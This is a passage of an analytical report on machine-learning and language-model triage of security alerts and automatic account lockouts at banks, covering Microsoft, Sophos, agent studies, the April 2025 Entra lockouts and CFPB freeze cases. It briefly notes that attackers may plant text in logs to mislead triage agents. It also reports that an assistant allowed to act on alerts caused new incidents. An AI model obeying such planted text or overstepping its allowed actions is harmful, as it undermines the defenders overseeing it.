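Too many links create what Freitas and Gharib call a "black hole", an incident that absorbs nearly every alert in the company. This can happen because customers' own rules produce almost half of all alerts, and some of those rules go off thousands of times a day. GraphWeaver therefore links a rule's alerts to those from other rules only if the rule averages fewer than 20 alerts a day and produces less than 6% of the organisation's total. It also excludes alerts that carry too many identifiers. With too few links, an attack appears as several small incidents that each look minor, and an intruder's steps may never be linked if they are more than a day apart.

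Freitas and Gharib report that 99% of the links are correct, based on customers' feedback and their colleagues' review of thousands of cases. This figure measures precision, so it does not count links the software failed to make. Microsoft's product makes billions of links a month, and a 1% error rate means ten million wrong links for every billion.

The errors also accumulate within an incident. Joining 20 alerts takes at least 19 links. If each link has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong link is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. For an incident of 100 alerts, it is about 63%. One wrong link can attach an innocent employee's laptop to an unrelated attack, and Freitas and Gharib warn that false links may lead to action against harmless users and devices. They also report a 7% reduction in the rate of incidents that contain only one alert, which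 they say saves customers millions of hours of investigation a year.

### Scoring an incident and suggesting what to do

The last steps take an alert or incident and produce a score, a grade or a recommended action. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes the model that Microsoft supplies to its customers. For each alert, the model takes the organisation, the product and rule that raised the alert, its category and severity, and 67 numerical measurements. The software combines the alerts in an incident and compresses the result to about 40 numbers. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then grades the incident as a true positive (a real threat), a false positive or a benign positive (harmless but worth knowing about).

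The training labels come from customers' analysts, who grade incidents as part of their normal work. If the alerts in an incident have different grades, the incident gets the most common one, and a tie counts as a real threat. The training data excludes ungraded incidents. Microsoft retrains the model weekly and runs it on new alerts every 15 minutes.

Across 12 regions, average precision was 87% and average recall 86%. The three grades were weighted equally, so these averages can be high even when results on attacks are weaker. In one region with detailed results, the model recognised 929 of 1,149 real threats, graded 170 as benign positives and 50 as false positives. Its recall for real threats was therefore 81%, and its precision was 88%. The 220 misses were 19% of the real threats. Freitas and Gharib call such misses rare, at 2.4%, but that figure is their share of all 9,160 incidents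 in the test.

Microsoft shows customers the model's grade as a recommendation only when the model is confident enough to be right about 90% of the time. As a result, 41% of incidents get a recommendation, and analysts start without one on the other 59%. The paper's introduction mislabels this 41% share as "recall".

The model for recommended actions recommends one of three: restricting a user account, cutting a device off from the network or stopping a virtual machine. It scored about 99% in testing, but the test contained only alerts on which analysts had taken one of these actions, usually restricting an account. The model therefore usually picks the action an analyst would pick after deciding to act, but the test did not cover the decision whether to act, so a bank could not use the score to justify locking accounts automatically. Freitas and Gharib wrote that full automation is often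 impractical because it requires such high confidence, 99% for example.

Microsoft released the GUIDE dataset with the paper so that other researchers could test their own methods. The dataset contains about a million graded incidents from 6,100 organisations over two weeks. It includes 1.6 million alerts, but only 26,000 of them have a record of the action an analyst took.

The main published advance on ordinary scoring models since these 2024 results is from Sophos. In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) trained a model mainly on what analysts had recently done with similar alerts. Its inputs include how often analysts investigated the same type of alert, at the same customer and at all customers, over the past day, week and month. In six months of live use, the system closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts, with a false-negative rate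 of 1.36%. Sophos's analysts usually spend one to 16 minutes on an alert. At five minutes each, closing that many automatically would save nearly 160,000 hours.

In Labrèche's talk, the example of an infostealer (a program that steals saved passwords) shows the weakness of scoring alerts one at a time. Two alerts about malware on a user's machine had low scores, probably because such alerts are often false. They were convincing only when read together with two high-scoring alerts about password theft on the same machine. Sophos is considering a version that scores whole incidents.

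Other vendors are building models that write out their reasoning. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes one from July 2026 that does this before giving a verdict, and claims that it makes triage more accurate. Independent evidence from working security centres is still scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, notes that some of the methods it covers have been tested at only one organisation or only in simulations.

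### How misses add up

Each step in the chain receives only what the previous one passed on. If r₁ is the share of attacks that the first step keeps, r₂ the share of the remaining attacks that the second keeps, and so on, then

overall recall = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

If three steps each keep 99% of attacks, together they keep about 97% (0.99³). Six such steps keep about 94%, and six steps at 95% keep only 74%. To keep 99% overall, each of six steps would have to keep more than 99.8%. A team that tests only its own step may be satisfied with 95%, but the bank would miss about a quarter of attacks if all six steps performed at that level.

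An attack usually sets off several alerts, which gives the bank more than one chance to detect it. Sophos accepts a small number of wrongly closed alerts for this reason. Suppose an attack sets off five alerts and a model has a 10% probability of wrongly closing each one. If the errors are independent, the probability of wrongly closing all five is one in 100,000. But if the errors have a common cause, such as the attacker using a trusted administrator's account, the probability could be close to one in ten.

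Running several models side by side has the same limitation. Two independent detectors that each catch 90% of attacks would together catch 99%, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Models that learned from the same labels, or that read the same incomplete logs, are likely to have such gaps in common. (In a chain, common gaps do less harm than multiplying each step's recall over all attacks would suggest, because an attack can be lost only once.)

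*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on the same 225 attack alerts. All five used the language model GPT-4.1 but followed different investigation procedures. They all missed the same 26 alerts. Given how many each agent missed on its own, no more than about nine would have escaped all five if their errors had been independent. The different procedures still helped, since at least one agent caught 88% of the attacks, while the best single agent caught only 60%.

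### Why closed alerts give no reliable labels

A model that closes alerts has to learn from alerts known to be malicious or harmless, but nobody learns whether a closed alert was harmless unless someone investigates it. At Sophos, alerts that analysts don't add to an investigation are immediately labelled benign. That label therefore covers alerts they checked and understood, alerts they judged too minor to pursue, and any attacks they didn't recognise.

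Turcotte and colleagues define a false negative as an alert that analysts judged worth investigating but the model missed, so their 1.36% false-negative rate mostly measures disagreement with the analysts. If analysts overlooked one attack in ten, a model that copied them perfectly would appear to have 100% recall but would really have 90%.

Automatic closing makes the problem worse. In the six months of data that Turcotte and colleagues used, the system had closed 728,834 of 1,202,868 alerts automatically. They excluded these from the training data so that the model wouldn't learn from its own decisions as though they were facts. Excluding them distorted the sample, because analysts had investigated 34% of the remaining alerts, compared with about 13% of the original total. A bank that wanted to use the resulting scores as probabilities for all its alerts would need to correct them in the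 way Elkan described.

Like Commonwealth Bank's model for abusive payment messages, the system gets no new training examples from the cases it misses. Some misses come to light later, when a victim complains or another alert exposes the intruder, but the attacks that stay hidden may be different. Only checking a random sample of closed alerts would show how many attacks they contain.

Microsoft's data have a similar gap. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that analysts do not grade every type of incident, which biases the training. They also acknowledge that different centres, and even analysts in the same centre, disagree about what counts as a benign positive.

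Leaving out difficult cases can also make a published result look better than it should. Turcotte and colleagues tested an older academic system, DeepCase, which leaves an alert unclassified when its confidence is low. On average, it left 8,558 of the 127,152 alerts in a test unclassified, and three quarters of those belonged to attacks. Its recall was 93% excluding the unclassified alerts and 67% including them.

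### Language models as triage analysts

Older models return a score, while an agent built on a language model can also search the logs, decide what to look up next and write an explanation. Visa uses a language model in a much more restricted way. According to Elastic, which supplies the software, Visa's first workflow of this kind deals with one rare alert about suspicious use of an identity on a mainframe, the large central computer that handles its transactions.

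The workflow has four stages. Every five minutes, a fixed query searches the last ten minutes of mainframe logs for the suspicious activity. If it finds any, a second query looks for the most recent log-in at the same terminal, which should identify the user. A language model then checks whether the records support that conclusion and writes a summary. Finally, the software puts the summary into a ticket for the incident response team.

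The second search used to take an analyst 10 to 20 minutes, and the workflow takes seconds. But the alert occurs only a few times a year, so this saves perhaps an hour or two annually. Visa chose this alert as a trial and plans to use the same four stages for others. The model depends on the assumption that only one person can use a terminal at a time. If an employee walked away without logging out and a colleague sat down, the summary could name the wrong person, and the model could not detect the error. Elastic calls the arrangement "human-on-the-loop", but the response team decides whether to escalate each case, so in the terms used here it is closer to a human in the loop.

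Practitioners elsewhere have also done better with narrow tasks. Ankit Gupta of Exeter Finance, a car-loan company, and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts summaries. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* reports that their average time to detect a threat fell by 36% and their time to respond by 22%. When they let the system make decisions or act on alerts, it caused new incidents, so they now require a person to approve every action. Language models also cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, so an attacker may be able to mislead an agent by planting text in the logs it reads.

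Tsegai and colleagues tested five agents that make the triage decision themselves. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company and drew 1,247 alerts from it, of which 225 belonged to attacks. Each agent started with one alert, searched the logs for evidence and then either escalated or dismissed it. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the simplest agent, which made a few searches and answered at once, did best.

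Many of the errors came from searches that found nothing. One agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search succeeded. An empty result may mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking agents to check their own work made the results worse. One agent corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones.

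Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent that can dismiss an alert only after it finds positive evidence that the alert is harmless or searches thoroughly. Separate instances of the model challenge its conclusion and make the final decision. The system missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It cost about 11 cents an alert, so processing the 400,000 false alerts a week in the earlier illustration would cost about $44,000. If the error rates held, about 4,700 of those alerts would still reach people, enough work for 39 analysts instead of 3,300. Running the agent on 400 billion raw events would cost about $44 billion a week, so cheaper filters have to come first.

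Banks have good reasons not to expect the same results. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of scanning, and the new agent caught 217 of those 220. It caught one of the five other attack alerts, but five are too few to support a conclusion. It also caught 19 of 20 at a second simulated company, but both companies come from the same research collection. It is also unclear how much the debate between agents helped. On a smaller sample, the investigating agent alone performed nearly as well at less than a fifth of the computing cost, and the difference in performance was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 was about 18 months old when the study appeared, so newer models may do better than the five original agents.

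The information a model receives can matter more than how advanced it is. *CT0* (2026) tested a security language model on about 1.6 million alerts from the same research collection, giving it only the type of alert and a rough count. When the model could pass on about a quarter of the alert groups, it kept 6% of the groups linked to attacks. Random selection would have kept about a quarter of them, and ranking the groups by number of alerts kept 42%.

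Amazon Web Services has published better results for its own agent. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent on 794 simulated cases based on real incidents. It recognised 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. The paper gives corresponding figures of 85 to 90% and 70 to 80% for experienced analysts, but these come from everyday operations rather than the same cases. The agent was worse at working out what had happened than at reaching the right verdict. In the attack cases, it found only 42% of the facts that experts expected a proper investigation to uncover.

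The 84% precision in that test looks high because about 60% of the cases were real attacks. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes another system of cooperating agents, cites estimates that 40% to nearly 99% of alerts are false. If 99% were false and the agent caught attacks and dismissed false alerts at the same rates as in the test, only about one in 28 of the alerts it escalated would be real, though it would still spare analysts nearly three quarters of the queue.

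That saving has to be compared with what people manage without help. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) cites an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. An attack is missed whether a model wrongly closes the alert or nobody has time to open it. A bank with a long backlog could therefore gain from an imperfect model if its analysts use the time saved to investigate more of the remaining alerts.

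### Reading a vendor's accuracy claim

Many of the figures banks see when buying such software are harder to interpret than these. Rapid7 (2025) claims a "99.93% benign alert closure rate with more than 8 trillion weekly alerts" but doesn't define the terms, so a buyer can't tell what the percentage measures. The company presumably doesn't mean that its software wrongly closes 0.07% of 8 trillion alerts, which would be 5.6 billion mistakes a week. It may be counting raw events as alerts.

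Anvilogic's *Global Financial Firm Cuts Alert Volume by 45% with AI-assisted Triage* reports that its software marked 95 of 213 sampled alerts at an unnamed financial company as benign, and that 93 of those decisions (98%) were correct. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.6% to 7.4%. The claimed saving of 71 hours a day, at 45 minutes an alert, implies that the software would close about 95 alerts a day. At those error rates, it could wrongly close about 200 to 2,500 alerts a year.

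Anvilogic does not report how many of the 213 alerts were real threats, so readers could not calculate the software's recall even if they knew its exact error rate. The two mistakes would mean that it missed 2% of the threats if there were 100, but 20% if there were ten.

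## Automatic lockout of staff accounts: Microsoft's attack disruption and the April 2025 error

The systems described so far mostly select what an analyst will look at. Some security software also locks an employee's account, or cuts a laptop off from the network, before an analyst has reviewed the activity. The argument for this is that an intruder can do serious damage in less time than a person needs to investigate.

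### How fast intruders move

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the interval between getting into a network and moving from the first machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It said the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

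An analyst who opens an alert ten minutes after the break-in and spends 20 minutes on it finishes a minute too late for the average intruder. Probably more than half of intruders are faster than average, because a few slow intrusions pull the average up. The average comes from a company that sells automated defences and covers only the intrusions it observed, but even twice that time would leave an analyst little room. Microsoft made the same case when it introduced its automation, estimating that analysts have less than 20 minutes once an attacker starts deploying ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files to extort payment.

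Attacks run by AI agents add to the pressure. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool that turns plain-language goals into commands for AI agents to carry out. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026). International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) adds that these were the fastest cases, not the average. The three-hour figure isn't comparable with CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time because it includes the work of finding a way in, which breakout time excludes.

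ARTEX also lets people with little skill attack many organisations at once, so analysts may face more intrusions as well as faster ones. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) names the South Korean banks Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana among the targets of attacks that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Praveen Raina, who runs operations and technology at the Singaporean bank OCBC, said people cannot respond to such agents at the same speed, according to UA.News' *OCBC technology chief says cyberattacks are a matter of time*.

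Speed was one problem in South Korea, but International Business Times reports that the institutions also lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Adding it stops some intrusions without locking anyone out by mistake.

### Shutting down at the first sign of trouble

ING's chief technology officer, Daniele Tonella, told Bloomberg TV on 2 December 2026 that the Dutch bank turns systems down "at the first smell of something not being exactly right". He said the bank always rates the risk of an intrusion above that of losing a service for a few hours. PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026) reports the interview. Tonella said "we" turn the systems down, so it is unclear whether software does it alone or a person gives the order.

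Recent losses support his ranking of the two costs. Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, a French bank, reportedly lost more than $133 million in a cyberattack in early November. Bendigo and Adelaide Bank was fined A$8 million on 24 November in the case described earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026).

But the decision to shut down also depends on how likely an intrusion is. Suppose an intrusion costs 100 times as much as an outage, and shutting down in time prevents the whole loss. By Elkan's rule, the bank should shut down when the probability of an intrusion is above 1 in 101. For most alerts in a security centre, the probability is well below that, so a bank that took Tonella's words literally and shut down at every alert would be closed most of the time. "The first smell" presumably means something stronger than an ordinary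 alert.

Another French bank, BRED Banque Populaire, shut down its online banking, its app and some transactions after an attack on 1 December. Journal du Net's *La BRED suspend ses services en ligne après une attaque informatique* (2026) confirms that the bank chose to do this to prevent fraud on customers' accounts. BRED said the next day that it had found no financial losses or fraudulent transactions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *French bank hit by cyberattack* (2026). The attackers did obtain customers' personal data and account numbers. Khaleej Times reports that the bank began to restore access on 3 December, so customers lost the service for roughly two days. Nobody can tell whether the attackers would have stolen money if BRED had stayed online.

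### What attack disruption does

A bank can avoid much of this cost by cutting off one account or laptop instead of a whole service. Microsoft Defender, a security product sold to banks and many other kinds of organisation, does this with a feature called automatic attack disruption. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) reports that the feature is on by default.

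Microsoft says attack disruption works in three stages. The software first combines signals from laptops and servers, staff identities, email and online applications into one incident. It then works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and finally restricts them. Its models include decision trees, neural networks, small language models and models that analyse the links between accounts and devices.

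*Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024) gives an example of how signals combine. An employee clicks a link in an email, and her laptop connects to an internet address. Her account then signs in from that same address. An account should not sign in from the address of a website its user has just visited, so the site probably passed her log-in details through to the real service and kept a copy of the resulting session for the attacker. Either event alone could be harmless, since employees click links all day and an unfamiliar sign-in may only mean that someone is travelling.

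The software can then take several kinds of action:

| Action | What it does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Disable user | Suspends the employee's account | Security staff enable it again |
| Contain user | Blocks use of the account on protected devices, without disabling the account itself | Temporary; staff can end it sooner |
| Isolate device | Cuts a workstation off from almost everything except security services | Expires after a set time; staff can release it sooner |
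| Contain device | Blocks traffic between a suspicious device and protected ones | Security staff release it |

Disabling an account does not stop a malicious program already running on the employee's laptop, as CyberExperts' *128 seconds to disruption* (2026) points out. Isolating the laptop does, but it also takes the employee offline.

To reverse an action, a member of the security team opens the incident, reads the reconstruction of the attack, selects the account or device and releases it. This is a human-on-the-loop arrangement. Microsoft warns staff to finish investigating first, since an early release could let the attacker continue. The warning is sensible, but it gives a cautious analyst a reason to leave an innocent colleague locked out. Everyone will know who released a real intruder, but few people outside the colleague's team will probably notice an extra afternoon's lockout.

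A bank can exempt user accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses from automatic actions in advance. It can also require a person's approval before the software makes any repair on a group of devices. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exemptions because they weaken the protection. To switch off the automatic actions altogether, a customer has to open a support case and explain why. It still receives the alerts after the actions are switched off.

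If the software disabled every administrator who could re-enable accounts, the bank might have nobody left to undo the mistake. But permanently exempting all administrators would leave the most powerful accounts, which intruders most want, unprotected. A reasonable compromise is to exempt one or two emergency accounts, keep their credentials offline and raise an alarm whenever anybody uses them.

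### How often it is wrong

Microsoft claims that attack disruption halts ransomware in three minutes on average. In a case it publicised in August 2026, the software acted within 128 seconds at QNET, a direct-selling company, and the intruder did not reach a second machine. Both times are well under the 29-minute average, but neither would have been short enough to stop the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's data. Microsoft chose to publish the QNET case, which was a success, so it does not show how often the software acts too late.

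Microsoft has published two confidence figures for these actions. In its product documentation, it says it maintains a confidence level of "99% or higher", which it defines as the precision of the detectors. In a 2025 post, it wrote that the software acts only above 99.99% confidence that an attack is under way. Both can be true if 99.99% is the score a case must reach and 99% is the minimum share of actions that turn out to be right. A bank should plan for the 99% figure, since a score of 99.99% may be poorly calibrated.

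Microsoft's software disrupts about 35,000 incidents a month, according to a figure relayed by Cyber Security News. At 99% precision, about 350 of those disruptions would be mistakes; at 99.99%, three or four would be. Each mistake could affect several accounts and laptops, because the software acts on whole incidents.

Microsoft tests new detectors in audit mode, in which they record what they would have done without doing it, and then releases the detectors in stages. It measures precision on real customer data, using its own models' outputs, evidence from its other products and experts' judgement. This is better than a laboratory test, but Microsoft is evaluating its own product, and its documentation gives no figure for recall.

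A bank also cannot assume that the average precision across all customers applies to its own staff, because precision, the share of lockouts that are correct, depends on how often employees are attacked. Suppose that across all customers the software makes 99 correct lockouts for each wrong one. At a well-defended bank with a tenth as many attacks per employee and the same rate of false alarms, it would make 9.9 correct lockouts for each wrong one, a precision of about 91%. With a hundredth as many attacks, about half the lockouts would be mistakes.

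The number of locked accounts that staff later restore doesn't show how many lockouts were correct either. *Level up your defense*, a post mainly about schools and universities by a Microsoft employee who posts as eyalh (2025), describes a case in which 44% of automatically disabled accounts were still disabled two weeks later. The employee infers that nobody needed them any more, which is plausible for the accounts of former students. It could also be that nobody had reviewed the cases. A correct lockout may also end in a restored account, once staff have removed the intruder and reset the password.

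Microsoft's newer predictive shielding feature makes errors harder to define because it restricts accounts that an intruder is likely to use next. An employee could lose some access even though no intruder has used her account. If the attack elsewhere in the network is real, the restriction is a false positive from her point of view, but the incident would still count as a success in a precision figure based on incidents.

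Even 99% is a far stricter threshold than costs alone would justify. If a wrongful lockout costs 500 in lost work and an intrusion costs 5 million (both illustrative), Elkan's threshold is about 1 in 10,000. A bank that acted on every suspicion above that level would lock out many people and soon turn the software off. Microsoft has another reason to leave weaker suspicions to its customers' analysts, which is that not all customers can judge the evidence for themselves.

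### The lockouts of April 2025

The best-documented wave of mistaken lockouts involved a different Microsoft product, Entra ID, which many organisations use to sign their staff in. Its Entra ID Protection feature flags accounts that may be at risk, for instance because their passwords have appeared in a collection of stolen ones. An organisation can set a rule to block any flagged account.

After an employee signs in, her applications hold a refresh token, a credential that keeps her signed in without asking for her password again. On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been recording some of these tokens, belonging to "a small percentage of users", in internal logs that should have held only information about them. It corrected the logging and cancelled the tokens as a precaution, and in doing so accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. Microsoft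 said it had no sign that anyone had used the tokens without permission.

*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) uses an administrator's log to show what happened at one organisation. At 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April, a Microsoft process added an application called MACE Credential Revocation. By 05:01 it had cancelled the administrator's refresh tokens. Entra flagged the account for "leaked credentials", and the administrator could no longer sign in to Microsoft Teams. Microsoft's service health dashboard showed no fault with Entra.

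Many administrators saw the new application appear just before their alerts and concluded that it was a faulty detector. BleepingComputer's *Widespread Microsoft Entra lockouts tied to new security feature rollout* (2025) reported this explanation on the Saturday evening. The outlet's later article, *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* (2025), corrected it, citing an advisory that Microsoft had sent to a customer. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) attributes the faulty-detector explanation to Microsoft, but also quotes the advisory, which blames the logging error. Customers' confusion was understandable, because Microsoft's support staff gave them differing explanations, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*.

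The administrators were right that the application had acted on their accounts. The log shows that it cancelled tokens, which suggests that Microsoft used it for the clean-up. But the administrators were probably wrong about why it did so, because it was apparently carrying out an instruction rather than wrongly flagging passwords.

Microsoft's dates also conflict with the evidence. According to its advisory, the alerts went out between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April. But the administrator's account was blocked at 05:01 on 19 April, and BleepingComputer had published its first report by that evening. The advisory's date is probably one day late, since the time of the block falls within the hours it gives.

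The total number of people affected is unknown. The Office 365 for IT Pros administrator had one blocked account, and TechRadar describes an organisation with about half a dozen. Information on recovery times is also incomplete. Microsoft told customers to mark the affected users as safe in Entra, and resetting a password also cleared the flag. Either takes minutes once an administrator knows that the alert is false, but finding that out took longer. According to BleepingComputer, one administrator wrote that a Microsoft engineer needed an hour to reclassify the case from a break-in to a lockout. Field Effect's *Microsoft leaked credentials false positives trigger widespread lockouts* describes hours of needless investigation and password resets over a holiday weekend. Microsoft told BleepingComputer that it had "mitigated the issue" and promised affected customers a review of the incident,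 but it did not say when the last account was working again.

Cancelling the tokens alone would have done little harm, because staff would only have had to sign in again. The lockouts happened because the cancellation also raised a flag, which other software treated as a reason to block. In one case, the error code showed that the block came from the organisation's own access rule, which had worked as designed but relied on false information.

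### Why the errors arrived together

A confidence score applies to one account at a time, so it does not indicate whether mistakes will be spread over the year or all occur on the same morning.

Suppose a bank has 40,000 staff, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrongly locked out on any day. On average, it wrongly locks out 0.4 employees a day, or about three a week. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a billion. But the mistakes could instead all come from a fault at the supplier that locks out 2,000 employees at once and happens once in 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. The daily average and each employee's risk would be the same as before.

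For n employees, each with probability p of a wrongful lockout, the variance of the daily number of lockouts N is

Var(N) = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two employees' lockouts. If the mistakes are independent, ρ is zero. In the second case it is only about 0.05, yet this makes the variance roughly 2,000 times as large, because the bank has so many employees for the correlation to act on.

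The two cases need very different preparation. If the help desk takes 15 minutes to check an employee's identity and restore the account, independent mistakes require about six minutes' work a day. Restoring 2,000 accounts takes 500 hours, so ten people would need more than a working week. The harm also grows faster than the number of lockouts. A payments team can manage without one of its ten approvers, but if all ten are locked out, payments stop. Elkan's rule doesn't account for this because it compares the costs of each decision separately.

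Errors caused by a supplier's fault do not cancel out within a bank, and they affect other banks with the same supplier at the same moment. PYMNTS reports that the Bank of England has raised a similar concern about encryption, warning that delay at one widely used technology provider could affect many firms at once. Staged release helps when the fault lies in a new detector, but the April lockouts came from a repair to Microsoft's own logs. The checks that Microsoft describes for new attack-disruption detectors might not have covered such a repair.

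Requiring evidence from separate sources gives better protection. In Partyka's example, a leaked-password flag alone would not be enough, because the pattern also requires a clicked link and a matching internet address. But all three signals come from Microsoft products, and a fault in something they share could affect them all. A bank can also limit the damage by capping the number of automatic suspensions.

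Whoever sets such a cap should not assume that a sudden burst of lockouts is false. In April 2025, BleepingComputer reasonably advised that a flurry of simultaneous alerts probably came from the rollout. In October 2026, however, attackers used ARTEX against customers of ConnectWise, which supplies software to companies that manage other organisations' computers. They tried to enter more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems, and iAfrica reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 as compromised. An administrator at one of those organisations could also have seen many alerts at once, some of them real. The number of alerts is much the same in both situations, so staff need other evidence, such as sign-ins from unfamiliar addresses or new rules that forward email outside the organisation.

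### A locked employee and a frozen customer

An employee locked out by mistake usually loses some hours of work, but the bank normally keeps paying her. The help desk can check who she is by asking her manager or looking at her staff pass. The bank has a strong reason to restore her access quickly because it bears most of the cost of her idle time. If mistakes become too frequent, it can change the access rule or choose another supplier. A contractor paid by the hour can lose pay, and if colleagues suspect an employee of wrongdoing, the harm to her may outlast the lockout.

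When a bank freezes a customer's account, she loses access to her money, perhaps on the day her rent is due. Unlike a locked-out employee, she has no manager to vouch for her. She must prove her identity, often by telephone, to staff who may not be able to see why the software flagged her account. Most of the harm falls on her rather than the bank, as it did on customers of Wells Fargo and Bank of America whose accounts were frozen because of automated fraud flags.

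## Wells Fargo and Bank of America: customers' accounts frozen on automated fraud flags

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer law against large banks, settled two cases over frozen accounts. Wells Fargo had frozen all of a customer's money over a single suspicious deposit. Bank of America had frozen the benefit cards of unemployed people after they reported thefts from those cards.

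Both banks settled through consent orders, accepting the CFPB's terms without a trial. Neither bank admitted or denied the findings, except for the facts that gave the CFPB authority over the case. The findings are therefore the agency's account, and no court tested them before the orders took effect.

Neither order describes a machine-learning model. Bank of America used a filter with three indicators, and the CFPB calls Wells Fargo's software only an "automated fraud detection system". The cases document how each bank acted on the flags and how customers tried to get their money back, but they provide no evidence of how accurate learned models are. A bank that uses a learned model has to make the same choices about flagged accounts, so the lessons probably carry over, although this is an inference.

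### Wells Fargo: every account frozen over one deposit

The CFPB's *Consent Order* against Wells Fargo (20 December 2022) is mostly about car loans and mortgages, with only a few paragraphs on frozen accounts. From at least 2011 until October 2016, an automated system flagged accounts with suspicious deposits "for employee review". If the bank believed, largely because of the system, that a deposit was fraudulent, it usually froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts as well. Customers could not get their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it.

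Suppose a customer has $2,800 of wages in her account and pays in a $400 cheque that the bank suspects is forged. She, or someone who has tricked her, might withdraw the $400 before the cheque bounces. A hold on the cheque prevents that. A freeze also blocks her access to the $2,800, which has nothing to do with the cheque, and once the bank closes the account she has to open another and redirect her wages. A freeze protects the bank better against a fraudster who is about to pay in more forged cheques, but one suspicious deposit is weak evidence of that.

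If employees reviewed the flagged accounts, a person was involved in the decisions, but the order does not record what the reviewers saw, how long they spent on each case or how many flags they rejected. The volume should not have prevented proper review. One million customers in 70 months is about 700 per working day, and at 20 minutes each, about 30 full-time employees could have reviewed them all. Even if they had cleared nine flagged accounts for every one they froze, about 300 employees would have been enough.

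Even careful reviewers would have done a lot of harm if they usually froze the whole account over a suspicious deposit. For review to be meaningful, reviewers need the authority to choose a milder action as well as to dismiss the flag.

A milder response to fraud flags would have helped innocent customers more than a more accurate system. Suppose the system flags 1,000 deposits, each belonging to a different customer, and 800 are fraudulent. If the bank freezes every account, 200 innocent customers lose access to all their money for two weeks. Raising the precision from 80% to 90% would cut that number to 100. If the bank instead held only the flagged deposits, even at 80% precision, the 200 innocent customers would each wait for one deposit and keep access to the rest of their money.

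In its press release, the CFPB blamed the freezes on "a faulty automated filter's determination" and left out the employee review mentioned in the order. The order does not describe the system as faulty or give an error rate. It is the better source because it is the legal document and the press release only summarises it. However, the bank had to consent to the order, which may have softened its wording, and "for employee review" may describe how the system was meant to work rather than what employees did each day.

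A bank that wants to avoid the same mistake should improve its detection if the filter was at fault, or change what happens after a flag if the response was too severe. The order's remedy fits the second explanation, since it restricts freezes and sets no standard for the filter's accuracy.

According to the CFPB, Wells Fargo was providing more than $160 million to more than one million affected customers, an average of about $160 each. The order set a minimum of $150 for each customer or group of joint account holders, so most probably received little more than that. For a customer left without any money for two weeks, $160 is about $11 a day. The same order awarded people whose cars the bank had wrongly repossessed $4,000 for transport and other expenses, on top of the costs of the repossession. A customer who could not pay her rent because of a freeze may have lost as much, but the order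 did not set a higher fixed sum for her.

### Bank of America: three indicators instead of an investigation

Twelve states, including California, paid unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards issued by Bank of America. US law requires a bank to investigate when a cardholder reports an unauthorised payment or withdrawal. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* against Bank of America (14 July 2022), the investigation must be reasonable and include at least a review of the bank's own records. The bank has ten business days to complete it, or usually 45 calendar days if it provisionally refunds the money.

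Until late September 2020, the bank's staff could compare a withdrawal's location with the cardholder's home and usual habits, review footage from its cash machines or ask the cardholder for more information. After reports of theft rose sharply that summer, the bank introduced what the CFPB calls the Fraud Filter.

| Date | What the bank did |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2020 | Began to refuse every report that met any one of three indicators, and to freeze the account |
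| Late September or early October 2020 | Ran the filter on more than 11,000 Californian reports that it had already paid, and took the refunds back |
| 4 October to 2 December 2020 | Kept refusing reports but, by mistake, did not freeze the accounts |
| About 17 December 2020 | Froze most of the accounts it had missed |
| 18 March 2021 | Replaced freezes with blocks, which cardholders could lift by verifying their identity |
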